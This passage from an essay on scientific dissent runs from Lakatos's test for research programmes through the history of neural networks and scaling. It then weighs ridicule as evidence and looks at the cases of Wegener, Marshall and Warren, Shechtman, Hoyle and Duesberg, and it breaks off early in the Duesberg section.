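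### Lakatos's test, and its missing deadline

People who love an idea tend to overestimate its promise, so they need a check. The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed one around 1970. He judged whole research programmes instead of single theories. A programme has a hard core of ideas that its members refuse to give up, and a protective belt of other assumptions that they adjust when a prediction fails. For example, to predict a planet's path from Newton's laws, an astronomer must add assumptions about the planets' positions and masses. If the planet strays from that path, the astronomer keeps the laws and looks for an unseen body that might be pulling on it.

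Lakatos thought persistence was legitimate as long as it led to discoveries. A research programme is progressing while it keeps predicting new facts and some of the predictions come true. For example, Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict the return of a comet, which reappeared in 1758. A programme is degenerating when its members only explain things after the event. Lakatos's example was Marxism. Marxists had predicted that the first socialist revolution would occur in the most industrialised society, and they explained only afterwards why it had occurred in Russia.

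The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* describes an amendment that Lakatos later accepted from his colleague Elie Zahar. Under it, an already known fact can count as new if nobody designed the programme to explain it. Astronomers had known for decades about an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but Einstein had built general relativity to solve other problems, so explaining the oddity counted in the theory's favour.

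Kuhn and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend raised what became the standard objection, that nobody can use Lakatos's test to decide when to stop, because he set no time limit and a programme that looks degenerate may be about to recover. Lakatos replied that they had confused judging a programme with advising people what to do about it. He wrote that it is rational to play a risky game but irrational "to deceive oneself about the risk", so a scientist may rationally stay with a degenerating programme, even after a rival has overtaken it, provided the scientist does not deny its poor record.

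For an individual this is a good answer, and it gives a usable way to tell persistence from stubbornness, because the persistent researcher admits to being behind. But Lakatos also advised journal editors to refuse papers from people who stay with a degenerating programme, and research foundations to refuse them money, so that they could mostly continue only in private. That brings the objection back, since a programme without money or publications has little chance to recover. Feyerabend argued that if institutions act on the test, they will end some programmes that would have recovered, but if nobody acts on it, having the test hardly differs from having no rules.

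In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's active help, compared two research programmes on why groups differ in average IQ, and judged that the environmental one was degenerating relative to its hereditarian rival. In 1987 James Flynn reported that scores had risen sharply from one generation to the next, which heredity could not explain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this put the environmental programme in the lead. A foundation that had followed Urbach's verdict and Lakatos's advice would have stopped funding the programme that later pulled ahead.

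### The perceptron and what Minsky and Papert proved

Neural networks are a good case for trying out these ideas, because they went through two long declines between 1958 and 2012.

Rosenblatt's perceptron had a grid of light sensors, a layer of "association units" that received signals from the sensors through fixed, random connections, and an output unit. Only the weights leading into the output unit could change. Rosenblatt showed that if some setting of those weights would classify the training examples correctly, his learning procedure would find one after a finite number of corrections. For some tasks, no such setting exists.

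Consider an output unit with two inputs, x and y, each either 0 or 1. It fires when w₁x + w₂y > t, where w₁ and w₂ are the weights and t is a threshold. If both weights are 1 and the threshold is 1.5, the unit fires only when both inputs are on, so it computes the logical function AND. Exclusive-or, or XOR, requires it to fire when exactly one input is on:

| x | y | Should the unit fire? | Condition |
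|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No | 0 ≤ t |
| 1 | 0 | Yes | w₁ > t |
| 0 | 1 | Yes | w₂ > t |
| 1 | 1 | No | w₁ + w₂ ≤ t |

If w₁ and w₂ are each greater than t, their sum is greater than 2t, which is at least t because t is zero or more. That contradicts the last row, so no choice of weights will work.

Adding one unit between the inputs and the output makes it possible to compute XOR. Let h be a unit that computes AND, and let the output unit fire when x + y − 2h > 0.5. With one input on, the total is 1 and the output unit fires. With both on, the total is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and it does not fire. XOR is a small example of what a single unit cannot compute, and this limitation gets worse quickly as the number of inputs grows. A single unit can compute 14 of the 16 possible functions of two inputs, but only 1,882 of the 65,536 functions of four.

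Papert and his MIT colleague Marvin Minsky published a general analysis in their book *Perceptrons* (1969). They let each association unit compute any function of the points it received, but limited the number of points. They proved that a perceptron can tell whether the number of lit points in an image is odd or even only if at least one unit receives the entire image. XOR is the two-point version of this task, and it is easy when one unit receives both inputs. Telling whether a figure is all in one piece requires some unit to receive more and more points as the image grows. So a perceptron could not make these judgements by weighing small local observations.

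Minsky and Papert's theorems were correct, but they covered only networks with one layer of adjustable weights. They offered no proof about networks with several. Their "intuitive judgment" was that extending the work to multiple layers would be sterile, and they wrote that confirming or rejecting this was an important research problem.

### How the "official history" exaggerated the proof

For *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, the sociologist Olazaran (1991) interviewed participants in the United States and read the papers of the period. He found that researchers had known about the main limitations of neural networks for years before Minsky and Papert's critique, and that many of them had already left the field. In the version that many researchers later learned, Minsky and Papert had proved that neural networks were a dead end, and the field gave them up as a result.

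Rosenblatt himself had published fifteen of the problems in 1962, including the lack of an efficient way to train the earlier layers of a network. He also explained that a simple perceptron that had learned to recognise a square on the left of its grid would not recognise one on the right, because it compared only which sensors were lit. He called the difficulty of separating a figure from its background one of "the most baffling impediments" to progress, and this became a central topic of Minsky and Papert's book seven years later. In a 1961 review, J. K. Hawkins had already used XOR as an example of a function that a single layer could not compute. He wrote that several layers could compute any logical function, but that nobody had found a general way to train the intermediate ones.

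At Stanford, Bernard Widrow's group spent years looking for a general rule for training networks with two adjustable layers. Widrow could train the first layer when the second was fixed, because he could then calculate what the first layer ought to produce. He told Olazaran that the group "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded" in the general case. By the mid-1960s its members were moving to adaptive filters and antennas, where their single-layer learning rule worked well. Charles Rosen's group at the Stanford Research Institute, which had built a neural-network machine called Minos, turned to Shakey, a mobile robot that relied mainly on symbolic methods. Rosenblatt continued with perceptrons but spent more and more of his time on experiments on memory in rats. He died in a boating accident in 1971.

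Funding had also moved toward symbolic AI before 1969. The Office of Naval Research helped pay for Rosenblatt's machine, but the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) supported symbolic AI on a larger scale. In 1963, ARPA gave MIT about $2 million for Project MAC, a computing programme that included Minsky's AI group. KubeDojo's *The Perceptron's Fall* notes that Olazaran quoted Marvin Denicoff, an official at the naval office, on this difference in funding.

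In a later article, *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, Olazaran (1996) asked why people came to believe that the proof had settled the matter. He argued that symbolic AI had by then become an established field, with its own funding and authorities, and that this reading of the proof helped to justify its position. Researchers at the time could read the same theorems as a reason to give up or to work on networks with more layers. After neural networks revived in the 1980s, researchers rewrote the history again.

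Olazaran's evidence supports this account better than it supports his general theory of science, which holds that one side's technical superiority results from winning a controversy and so cannot be the cause of the win. Widrow stopped because he could not train the networks he wanted and something else was working, not because Minsky's allies outmanoeuvred him. The book clearly explained a retreat that was already well under way. It probably discouraged newcomers, but it did not create the obstacle or prove that nobody could overcome it.

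Rosenblatt does well by Lakatos's standard because, although his programme had stalled by the mid-1960s, he had said in print where it was stuck. His publicity had been less careful. In 1958 the New York Times reported that the Navy expected the perceptron eventually to walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. Opponents drew attention to such claims, and Olazaran found that Rosenblatt's reputation for exaggeration lasted longer than the memory of his candour about technical problems.

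### Backpropagation and a second decline

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a paper in *Nature* that made backpropagation famous. Others had worked out versions of it earlier, including Paul Werbos in his 1974 doctoral thesis. With backpropagation, researchers could work out how much each unit in a hidden layer contributed to an error in the output, which Widrow had been unable to do.

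Rosenblatt's units were either on or off, so a tiny change in a weight usually had no effect at all, and gave no hint of which way to adjust it. Backpropagation uses units whose output changes smoothly. The program runs an example through the network, measures the error at the output, and works backwards. The blame δ for a hidden unit j is

δⱼ = f′(aⱼ) × Σₖ wₖⱼ δₖ,

where the sum runs over the units k that receive its signal, wₖⱼ is the weight of each connection, and f′(aⱼ) is how strongly the unit's output responds to a small change in its total input aⱼ. A hidden unit therefore gets more blame if it has strong connections to units that contributed to the error. The program then changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this for many examples. A network trained in this way can learn XOR without anyone telling the hidden units what to compute.

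Interest revived quickly, but by the late 1990s many machine-learning researchers had moved on again. One reason was that the early layers of a deep network hardly learned. With the smooth units then in common use, f′ in the formula was never more than 0.25, so if the weights are around 1, ten layers multiply the blame by at most 0.25¹⁰, or about one millionth. Meanwhile, in 1995, Corinna Cortes and Vladimir Vapnik at Bell Labs introduced the modern form of the support vector machine, which separates two classes of examples with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. Its training always reaches the best solution to the problem as stated, whereas a neural network could get stuck in a poor one. Support vector machines also had a better mathematical theory.

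The researchers who stayed with neural networks have described the years that followed as a kind of exile. Hinton has recalled that NIPS, a leading conference, rejected one of his papers because it had already accepted another on deep learning. In 2007 NIPS turned down a proposal for a deep-learning workshop, and the organisers held an unofficial one nearby. As late as 2012, Yann LeCun withdrew a paper from a major computer-vision conference after hostile reviews, although it reported record results on standard tests of labelling the objects in a scene. These stories come from people who were later proved right, and conferences reject most of the papers they receive. *Science* also published work by Hinton on deep networks in 2006, so the exclusion was never complete.

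Much of the support in these years came from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which funds small groups of scientists working on long-term questions. It had helped bring Hinton to Toronto in 1987. In 2004 it backed a programme under his leadership that included LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, at a cost of a few hundred thousand dollars a year. The money paid mainly for meetings and kept a scattered group in contact. Lakatos thought a foundation should refuse this sort of grant. Duerr and Fischer's comparison of costs with possible gains better explains why it was sensible, since CIFAR stood to lose very little.

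The big victory came in 2012, in a contest based on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Programs had to sort images into 1,000 categories after training on 1.2 million examples. They could make five guesses per image, and an image counted as an error if none was right. AlexNet, which Hinton's students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever built with him, had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the best entry by another team. Within about two years, most computer-vision researchers had switched to neural networks.

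### What the holdouts knew in 1995

AlexNet used backpropagation and had much the same overall design as the networks LeCun built at Bell Labs in 1989. Whether its developers and their colleagues had been right all along, or became right when the data and hardware arrived, depends on what evidence they could show before then.

By 1995, neural network researchers had substantial results. LeCun's 1989 network learned to read handwritten digits from envelopes. It had about 10,000 adjustable weights, trained on 7,291 digits for three days on a workstation, and misread 5% of new ones. In 1993, TD-Gammon, a neural network by Gerald Tesauro of IBM, lost a 40-game backgammon match against a former world champion by a single point. Mathematicians had also proved that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function, given enough units, though this didn't guarantee that training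 would find the right weights.

Supporters of neural networks could not show that they were generally better than the alternatives. When LeCun and colleagues compared methods for reading digits in 1998, the best combination of neural networks misread 0.7% of the digits and the best support vector machine misread 0.8%. Neural networks had no comparable success with photographs of ordinary objects.

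Two bets made at Bell Labs in March 1995 illustrate informed opinion at the time. Larry Jackel, who ran LeCun's department, bet Vapnik a dinner that by 2000 people would understand quantitatively why large neural networks worked well on large databases. Vapnik bet that by 2005 nobody in their right mind would still use neural networks essentially like those of 1995. Both men lost the bets they had proposed. Neural networks proved useful long before anyone understood why they worked, so Jackel was right to pursue them but too confident about the theory.

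Hinton later said the early networks had disappointed because the labelled datasets were thousands of times too small, the computers were millions of times too slow, and researchers had chosen poor starting weights and the wrong kind of unit. AlexNet had about 6,000 times as many weights as LeCun's 1989 network and trained on about 165 times as many images. Its units also passed on positive signals without shrinking them, which reduced the problem of vanishing gradients.

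The answer therefore depends on the claim. The holdouts said that layered networks could learn useful features from examples, and they had evidence for this by 1989. Anyone who said in 1995 that neural networks were the best method for recognising objects in photographs was wrong, and remained so for over a decade. The holdouts were also wrong about some remedies. Hinton's group attracted attention in 2006 by training deep networks one layer at a time before applying backpropagation, but AlexNet succeeded without this step. Few holdouts had said in advance how much data or computing power success would require, which would have been a new prediction in Lakatos's sense. In 1995, it was reasonable to move to support vector machines, and also reasonable to keep working on neural networks, as LeCun did.

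Hardware explains the second decline better than the first. The fastest computers of 1970 were at least as quick as LeCun's workstation, so someone with backpropagation and a large budget might have trained a similar network then. Rosenblatt and Widrow mainly lacked the training method, and they had no way of knowing whether finding it would take five years or fifty.

### Scaling as a minority bet

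The victory of 2012 persuaded most researchers to use neural networks, but far fewer concluded that making them larger mattered most. Throughout the 2010s many worked on new designs for particular tasks. Sutskever was an exception, arguing in a 2014 talk that a very big network trained on a large dataset was guaranteed to succeed. A year later he co-founded OpenAI. In 2020 it released GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as its predecessor. Google had invented the transformer, the architecture GPT-3 was built on, and had much more computing power, but it did not build a comparable model first.

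Nobody seems to have surveyed researchers on scaling before GPT-3, so the size of the minority is unknown. But Michael and colleagues found that only 17% of respondents accepted a strong scaling hypothesis for language in 2022, and the figure is unlikely to have been much higher before the main evidence came in.

Scaling passed Lakatos's test unusually well. Kaplan and colleagues published their power law in January 2020, and GPT-3's prediction error followed the same trend over roughly another hundredfold increase in computing power. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had forecast GPT-4's final error from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power. GPT-3 could also pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict text. These successes don't establish the scaling hypothesis.

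Many of today's leading advocates of scaling were therefore dissenters, or students of dissenters. They are badly placed to argue that an idea must be poor because few people work on it, since that argument would have counted against their own idea in 1995. A critic such as LeCun also does not need to convince the majority before building an alternative, because world models are worth working on if they might succeed. But this kind of research costs more than it used to. CIFAR risked a few hundred thousand dollars a year on neural networks, whereas LeCun's company has raised about $1 billion.

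None of this makes it more likely that scaling will fail. A critic who wants others to accept that scaling has already reached its limits needs the same kind of evidence as anyone else. Under Lakatos's rule, critics who persist also have to acknowledge the scaling forecasts that proved right, as Rosenblatt acknowledged what his perceptron could not do. Having once held out successfully doesn't show that a critic is right now, because LeCun and Hinton held out together for neural networks and now disagree about whether LLMs understand what they write.

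## The argument that ridiculed outsiders are often vindicated

A critic who has no earlier success to point to can still point to other people's. The argument usually goes like this:

1. Experts ridiculed many great ideas before accepting them.
2. Experts now ridicule this critic.
3. The critic therefore deserves more belief than the evidence alone would justify.

*The Galileo Gambit* (2017), by David Gorski, an American surgeon who blogs as Orac, describes how sellers of alternative medicine use this argument. They compare themselves to Galileo and often list famous experts who declared something impossible. Gorski points out that Galileo is an odd choice, because the Church, not his fellow scientists, persecuted him. Some of the listed experts also look less foolish in context. One is a British surgeon who supposedly said in 1873 that the abdomen, chest and brain would always be closed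 to surgery. At the time, infection could kill nearly half the patients in some abdominal operations.

Marcus has described his own reception as ridicule followed by vindication. In March 2022 he wrote that scaling laws were observations that might stop holding, unlike the law of gravity, and that AI would need new architectures. Marcus (2024), in *Satya Nadella and the three stages of scientific truth*, recalls that hundreds of people derided the essay and that the field often treated him as a pariah. Then, in November 2024, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that scaling laws were not physical laws and that some scepticism about them was healthy. Marcus called this sequence "textbook Schopenhauer", after a saying that every truth is first ridiculed, then opposed, then accepted as self-evident. Nobody has found that saying in Schopenhauer's works. In the closest passage, from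 1818, he wrote that truth enjoys only a brief triumph between being condemned as paradoxical and being dismissed as trivial.

The essay contains some evidence, since Nadella's remarks closely resemble what Marcus had written. But Nadella was describing an open debate, and Marcus notes that Dario Amodei had denied seeing any sign of a slowdown that same week. The three stages of ridicule, opposition and acceptance aren't further evidence, because false ideas are also ridiculed and opposed, and their supporters can always say that acceptance is still to come.

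### What ridicule is worth as evidence

The argument depends on how often ridiculed ideas turn out to be good, but the famous examples show only that good ideas often attract ridicule. People remember the dissenters who won, but textbook writers have no reason to mention a chemist who spent thirty years on a theory that failed. Orac quotes the science writer Michael Shermer, who guessed that for every Galileo there are a thousand or ten thousand unknowns whose claims never held up, though nobody has counted them. A few failed dissenters stay famous, such as the astronomer Fred Hoyle, who rejected the Big Bang, and the biologist Peter Duesberg, who denied that HIV causes AIDS, but both had made their names with other work.

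An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that 1,000 people dissent from their fields for many years and that 2% of them, or 20, are right. Suppose also that colleagues ridicule 90% of those who are right and 60% of those who are wrong. They then ridicule 18 people who are right and 588 who are wrong, so the chance that a ridiculed dissenter is right is

18 / (18 + 588) ≈ 3%.

A book of famous vindications would tell the stories of the 18 and leave out the 588. Ridicule has raised the chance of being right from 2% to 3%, and even this small increase depends on the assumption that colleagues ridicule the right more often than the wrong. Other assumptions give other results:

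| Share of right dissenters who face ridicule | Share of wrong dissenters who face ridicule | Chance that a ridiculed dissenter is right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 3.0% |
| 90% | 90% | 2.0% |
| 60% | 90% | 1.3% |
| 90% | 10% | 15.5% |

Ridicule would be a good sign that a dissenter is right only if experts hardly ever ridiculed dissenters who were wrong, as in the last row, and that seems unlikely. A successful prediction is much stronger evidence. If 80% of dissenters who are right and 10% of those who are wrong would get a certain prediction right, one success would raise the chance that a dissenter is right from 2% to 14%. A second, independent success with the same odds would raise it to 57%.

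Alfred Wegener, Barry Marshall, Robin Warren and Dan Shechtman are famous because they were right, so their cases can't be used to estimate how often dissenters turn out to be right. The cases do show how experts resisted their ideas, how long the resistance lasted, and whether the experts had good reasons for it.

### Wegener's drifting continents

Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed in 1912 that the continents had once formed a single landmass and then drifted apart. The coastlines of Africa and South America fit together, and Wegener showed that their fossils and rocks matched too. Fossils of *Mesosaurus*, a small reptile that could hardly have swum across an ocean, occur only in southern Africa and South America. Rock formations that end on one side of the Atlantic continue on the other. Glaciers once covered parts of India and Africa that are now hot.

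Wegener could not identify a force strong enough to move a continent. He suggested the pull of the tides and a push towards the equator from the Earth's rotation. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that both were far too weak, and that the ocean floor was too strong for continents to plough through it. Wegener also relied on surveys that seemed to show Greenland moving away from Europe by tens of metres a year, when the real figure is about two centimetres. At a meeting of petroleum geologists in New York in 1926, Rollin Chamberlin of the University of Chicago repeated a colleague's remark that believing Wegener would mean forgetting seventy years of geology and starting again.

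The accepted view had serious problems too. Geologists explained the shared fossils by land bridges that had later sunk, although gravity measurements showed that continental rock is lighter than the ocean floor and so should not sink into it. The historian Naomi Oreskes has pointed out that geologists accepted the ice ages long before anyone could explain them, so the lack of a mechanism can't fully account for their rejection of drift. By 1931 the British geologist Arthur Holmes had published a better mechanism, slow currents of hot rock beneath the crust, but he had no way to test it. Given the evidence at the time, geologists had good reason to doubt Wegener, but not to treat drift as absurd.

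The decisive evidence came from measurements that nobody could have made in Wegener's lifetime. When lava cools, its minerals record the direction of the Earth's magnetic field, and in the 1950s geophysicists used old rocks to trace where the magnetic pole had apparently been. The paths from European and North American rocks differed, but they roughly coincided if the Atlantic was closed. In the early 1960s the American geologists Harry Hess and Robert Dietz proposed that new ocean floor forms along underwater ridges and spreads out to both sides. In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews reasoned that, because the Earth's field reverses from time to time, the floor should carry magnetic stripes that match on either side of a ridge, which ships could check. Lawrence Morley had independently had the same idea, but two journals rejected his paper, and one referee thought it better suited to cocktail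 parties. In 1966 a survey of the South Pacific found stripes that were almost perfect mirror images.

By about 1968 most earth scientists had accepted that the continents move, more than fifty years after Wegener proposed it and almost forty after he died. The theory they accepted, plate tectonics, differed from his. In plate tectonics, large plates carry continents and ocean floor together, so the continents don't plough through the ocean floor. Jeffreys had been right that they couldn't, but he rejected the new theory until his death in 1989.

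### Marshall, Warren and the ulcer bacterium

In the early 1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, two doctors in Perth, Australia, proposed that bacteria caused stomach ulcers. Most doctors at the time blamed excess acid and thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live in. Kao (2000), in *Barry Marshall, MD, and Robin Warren, MD*, gives the popular version of what followed, in which the medical community "widely ridiculed" their discovery and Marshall tested it by drinking the bacteria, getting ulcers and curing them with antibiotics.

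*Ulcers and Bacteria I*, by the philosopher Paul Thagard (1997), reconstructs the events in more detail. In 1979 Warren, a pathologist, noticed spiral bacteria in samples of inflamed stomach lining. Marshall, a trainee who joined him in 1981, organised a study of 100 patients and found the bacteria in all 13 who had ulcers of the duodenum, the part of the gut just below the stomach. In January 1983 he submitted the results to a meeting of Australian gastroenterologists. The organisers accepted 59 of the 67 submissions but not his. When Marshall drank the bacteria in 1984, he developed gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach, but no ulcer, so the experiment did not show that the bacteria cause ulcers.

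Some of the hostility was personal and went both ways. Walter Peterson, a gastroenterologist who doubted the theory, told Good Morning America that Marshall had come across as a zealot and had called Peterson and his colleagues the "Acid Mafia". But the physician Kimball Atwood argued in a 2004 essay in *Skeptical Inquirer* that the two men's ostracism is largely a myth, and the dates support him. In 1983, the year of the rejection, Marshall presented his results at a workshop in Brussels, where they interested researchers from several countries. *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, published letters from both men that year and their full study in 1984, despite negative referee reports. According to *Ulcers and Bacteria II* (Thagard, 1997), microbiologists had no stake in the acid theory and quickly began finding the bacteria in their own patients, which made gastroenterologists take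 the idea more seriously. By 1989 researchers had published well over 100 papers on it.

People who were not yet convinced in the mid-1980s that bacteria caused ulcers had good reasons. Atwood notes in *H. pylori, Plausibility, and Greek Tragedy* (Science-Based Medicine) that drugs against acid healed more than 90% of ulcers, compared with about 30% for a placebo. The ulcers usually came back when patients stopped the drugs, which suggested that acid was not the whole explanation but did not point to bacteria. Most people who carry the bacteria never get an ulcer. The bacteria might have been more common in stomachs that were already diseased, and Thagard calls the evidence that they caused ulcers "meager" at that stage.

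Treatment trials supplied the missing evidence. Marshall and his colleagues randomly assigned 100 infected ulcer patients to different combinations of drugs. In 1988 they reported that ulcers had returned within a year in 84% of patients who were still infected and 21% of those who were not. Critics, including Peterson, objected that the treatment contained bismuth, which might heal ulcers in a way unrelated to bacteria. An Austrian team answered this objection in 1993 with a trial that left out bismuth. Ulcers returned in 85% of patients who took only an acid-reducing drug and 2% of those who also took antibiotics. In February 1994 an expert panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients.

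The resistance lasted about eleven years. Researchers spent most of that time testing the idea, as a field should when a promising claim lacks proof. Many practising doctors still prescribed only antacids in 1996, and by then they had little excuse.

John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor who may have had the same idea much earlier, fared far worse. From 1958 he treated ulcers with a mixture of antibiotics, and he eventually claimed to have treated about 30,000 patients with almost no failures. An American medical journal rejected his paper, and Greek regulators refused to approve the drug. In 1967 he proposed a trial in which 50 patients would receive his treatment and 50 the usual one. He wrote that he could understand why regulators wouldn't approve the drug, but not why they wouldn't test it. The authorities refused again. A medical disciplinary committee fined him the next year, and he died in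 1980.

Lykoudis's treatment probably worked, since modern doctors also combine antibiotics. But he had never seen or grown the bacteria he blamed, and he relied on testimonials instead of keeping a proper record of results. In *The case of John Lykoudis revisited*, published in Science-Based Medicine, Gorski concludes that his contemporaries had no good way to tell him from a quack. They would have ridiculed him equally in either case, so the ridicule was not evidence either way. His case also shows that the selection effect can hide dissenters who were right. He is known outside Greece mainly because Marshall later edited a book about Marshall's own forerunners.

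### Shechtman's crystals and Pauling's doubts

In April 1982 Shechtman, an Israeli materials scientist working at the US National Bureau of Standards, sent a beam of electrons through a rapidly cooled alloy of aluminium and manganese. The electrons scattered into sharp spots, a sign that the atoms were ordered. But the spots formed rings of ten, indicating fivefold symmetry, like that of a pentagon, which according to textbooks no crystal could have.

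The textbooks had a proof. They defined a crystal as a pattern of atoms that repeats at regular intervals, so there must be a shortest distance, *a*, by which one can shift the pattern and have it match itself. If the pattern also has fivefold symmetry, a shift of the same length in a direction 144° away must work too, because 144° is two fifths of a full turn. Making both shifts, one after the other, must therefore also produce a match. Together they move the pattern by

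2*a* cos 72° ≈ 0.62*a*,

which is less than the shortest possible distance, a contradiction.

The proof is correct, but it applies only to patterns that repeat. In the 1970s the mathematician Roger Penrose described pairs of tiles that cover a surface in an orderly pattern with fivefold symmetry that never repeats. Shechtman's alloy, later called a quasicrystal, was a three-dimensional relative of these patterns. Experts had applied a sound result too broadly, as they had with Minsky and Papert's theorems about perceptrons.

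Shechtman has recalled that the head of his research group told him to reread the textbook and later asked him to leave. One journal rejected his first paper, but in November 1984 *Physical Review Letters* published another, written with three colleagues. Other laboratories soon reproduced the result. Sceptics suspected twinning, in which several ordinary crystals grow together at an angle and imitate a symmetry that none of them has. The suspicion was reasonable because twinning was a familiar source of error and the first grains were too small for the X-ray methods that crystallographers trusted most. In 1987 teams in France and Japan produced larger grains, and X-rays confirmed the symmetry. Most of the resistance had therefore ended within about five years of the discovery and three of its publication. In 1992 the International Union of Crystallography removed the requirement of repetition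 from its definition of a crystal.

Linus Pauling rejected quasicrystals until his death in 1994. He had won the 1954 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work on the chemical bond, and few people knew more about crystal structures. According to Shechtman, he said, "There is no such thing as quasicrystals, only quasi-scientists." In 1987 Pauling proposed that the alloys were twins of a crystal whose repeating unit was a cube of 820 atoms. The next year he proposed a cube of 1,012 atoms for another alloy. He could fit a structure to each material after the experiments were done, but he did not predict the results of new ones, so by Lakatos's standard his programme was degenerating. Shechtman received the Nobel Prize in 2011.

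Pauling at first defended the established view, then became a persistent dissenter once a new one took hold. He had been right about many structures when others were wrong, but that did not help him here. A reader commenting on Orac's essay noted the irony that people still cite Pauling's authority for vitamin C cures when he could be this wrong in his own field.

### What studies of rejected work can show

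The physicist Juan Miguel Campanario searched Nobel laureates' lectures, memoirs and interviews for accounts of resistance to their work. *Rejecting and resisting Nobel class discoveries* (Campanario, 2009) lists 19 laureates whose prize-winning discoveries met with scepticism and 24 who had trouble getting such work past editors or referees. For example, *Nature* at first rejected Paul Lauterbur's paper on what became magnetic resonance imaging, and both *Nature* and *Science* turned down an early report by Kary Mullis on the standard method of copying DNA.

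In other cases "resistance" is too strong a word. When Hans Krebs submitted his discovery of the citric acid cycle in 1937, *Nature* told him it had enough letters for seven or eight weeks and offered to hold his until there was room. He sent it to another journal, which published it within two months. A referee found real mistakes in Robert Laughlin's first theory of the fractional quantum Hall effect, and Campanario accepts that rejecting it was justified. Macfarlane Burnet responded to a rejection by collecting more data, as the editor's criticism had implied he should.

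More than 500 people had won a Nobel Prize in physics, chemistry or medicine by the time of the study, so the 43 cases amount to less than a tenth of them, even if the lists don't overlap. The true share could be much higher, because many laureates may never have written about resistance to their work, and Campanario says the sample was not systematic. Even a perfect survey of laureates would show only how often successful scientists had met resistance. Measuring how often resisted ideas succeed would also require counting everyone who met resistance and never won a prize.

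Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero came closer to such a count in 2015, because they started with submissions rather than successes. They followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals about ten years earlier. The journals accepted 62, and other journals eventually published 757 of the rest. The three journals had rejected all 14 of the papers that became the most cited, and their editors had turned down 12 of those without consulting referees.

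The result is less damning than it sounds, as the statistician Stats Guy explains in the blog post *Does peer review fail to spot outstanding research?*. The journals accepted 6.2% of all submissions, so if they had chosen at random, the chance of rejecting all 14 would have been 0.938¹⁴, or about 40%. The study therefore suggests that editors are not very good at recognising outstanding work, but it doesn't show that they are biased against it. If each of these papers had had a 30% chance of acceptance, the chance of rejecting all 14 would have been under 1%, although singling out the top 14 after seeing the data exaggerates the contrast.

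Reviewers do better across the whole range of papers. Siler and his colleagues found that papers with more favourable reviews generally received more citations. Clancy's *What does peer review know?* reports a similar finding by David Card and Stefano DellaVigna in economics, where papers with better reviews received more citations even among those that leading journals rejected. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* (2018) found that rejected papers received, on average, about 40% as many citations as the median paper in the journals that eventually published them.

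None of these studies measures the base rate this argument depends on, which is how often ridiculed outsiders turn out to be right. Few rejected manuscripts are acts of dissent, citations don't show that a paper is true, and ten years would have been too short to vindicate Wegener. To measure the rate, researchers would have to list a field's persistent dissenters, including obscure ones, before anyone knew the outcome, and then follow their claims for decades. Nobody seems to have done this, so the 2% in the invented example could be several times too high or too low.

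Still, the studies support giving some weight to what most experts think, since their judgements are right more often than chance would predict. How much weight depends on what evidence the experts have and whether they have looked at it. Gastroenterologists who doubted Marshall in 1984 had years of data on acid to support them, while those who still doubted him after the trials of 1993 had very little. Ridicule deserves almost no weight in either direction, because it depends so much on a critic's manners and reputation. The mockery of Marcus in 2022 was therefore no reason to believe or disbelieve him. His claim was about what larger models would be able to do, so the relevant evidence is how those models later performed.

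## What separates productive from unproductive dissent

Productive dissent improves what a field knows or does, whether or not the dissenter is right. Fred Hoyle and Peter Duesberg each spent decades opposing a theory that almost all their colleagues accepted, and both were wrong. Astronomers still use much of Hoyle's work, but a government used Duesberg's ideas to help justify delaying treatment for people with a fatal disease.

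### Hoyle and the origin of carbon

In 1948 Fred Hoyle, a British astrophysicist, proposed that the universe had no beginning. His friends Hermann Bondi and Thomas Gold published a similar theory the same year. All three accepted that the universe was expanding, but thought that new matter slowly appeared in the gaps between galaxies, so the universe always looked much the same. This steady-state theory was easy to test because light from distant galaxies set out long ago, so if the universe had changed, those galaxies should differ from nearby ones. By the early 1960s, radio astronomers at Cambridge had found more faint, distant sources than an unchanging universe should contain. In 1965 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson reported microwave radiation coming from every direction, which the Big Bang theory explained as heat left over from the beginning. Hoyle conceded in *Nature* that year that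 the familiar version of his theory would have to be discarded, but he kept devising new versions until his death in 2001.

Hoyle's lasting work was on where the chemical elements come from. George Gamow, a supporter of the Big Bang, had hoped to show that they all formed in the first minutes of a hot universe. That process stalls soon after helium, because no nucleus with five or eight particles is stable. Hoyle had argued since 1946 that stars make the heavier elements, and the steady-state theory gave him another reason to study stars, because it described a universe with no hot beginning.

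It was hard to explain how stars make carbon. A star has to build it from three helium nuclei, but the first two form a beryllium nucleus that falls apart in about 10⁻¹⁶ seconds, and a third rarely arrives in time. Because carbon is common, Hoyle reasoned in 1953 that its nucleus must have an energy level just above the combined energy of beryllium and helium, which would make fusion far more likely. He predicted a level at about 7.7 million electronvolts, and physicists at the California Institute of Technology looked for it and measured 7.68. In 1957, Hoyle and three colleagues published an account of how stars make most of the heavier elements, and its main ideas are still in textbooks.

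Other astronomers could accept all this without accepting the steady-state theory. Hoyle even helped his opponents in 1964, when he and Roger Tayler calculated that stars could not have made all the helium in the universe, but that a hot, dense early phase would have made about the right amount. This agreement with the observed amount is now one of the main arguments for the Big Bang.

### Duesberg and South Africa

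Duesberg, a molecular biologist at Berkeley, argued in 1987 that HIV was harmless. He later blamed AIDS on recreational drugs and on AZT, an early drug against the virus. Some of his questions were fair at first, because people usually fell ill years after infection and nobody could yet explain how the virus destroyed so many immune cells.

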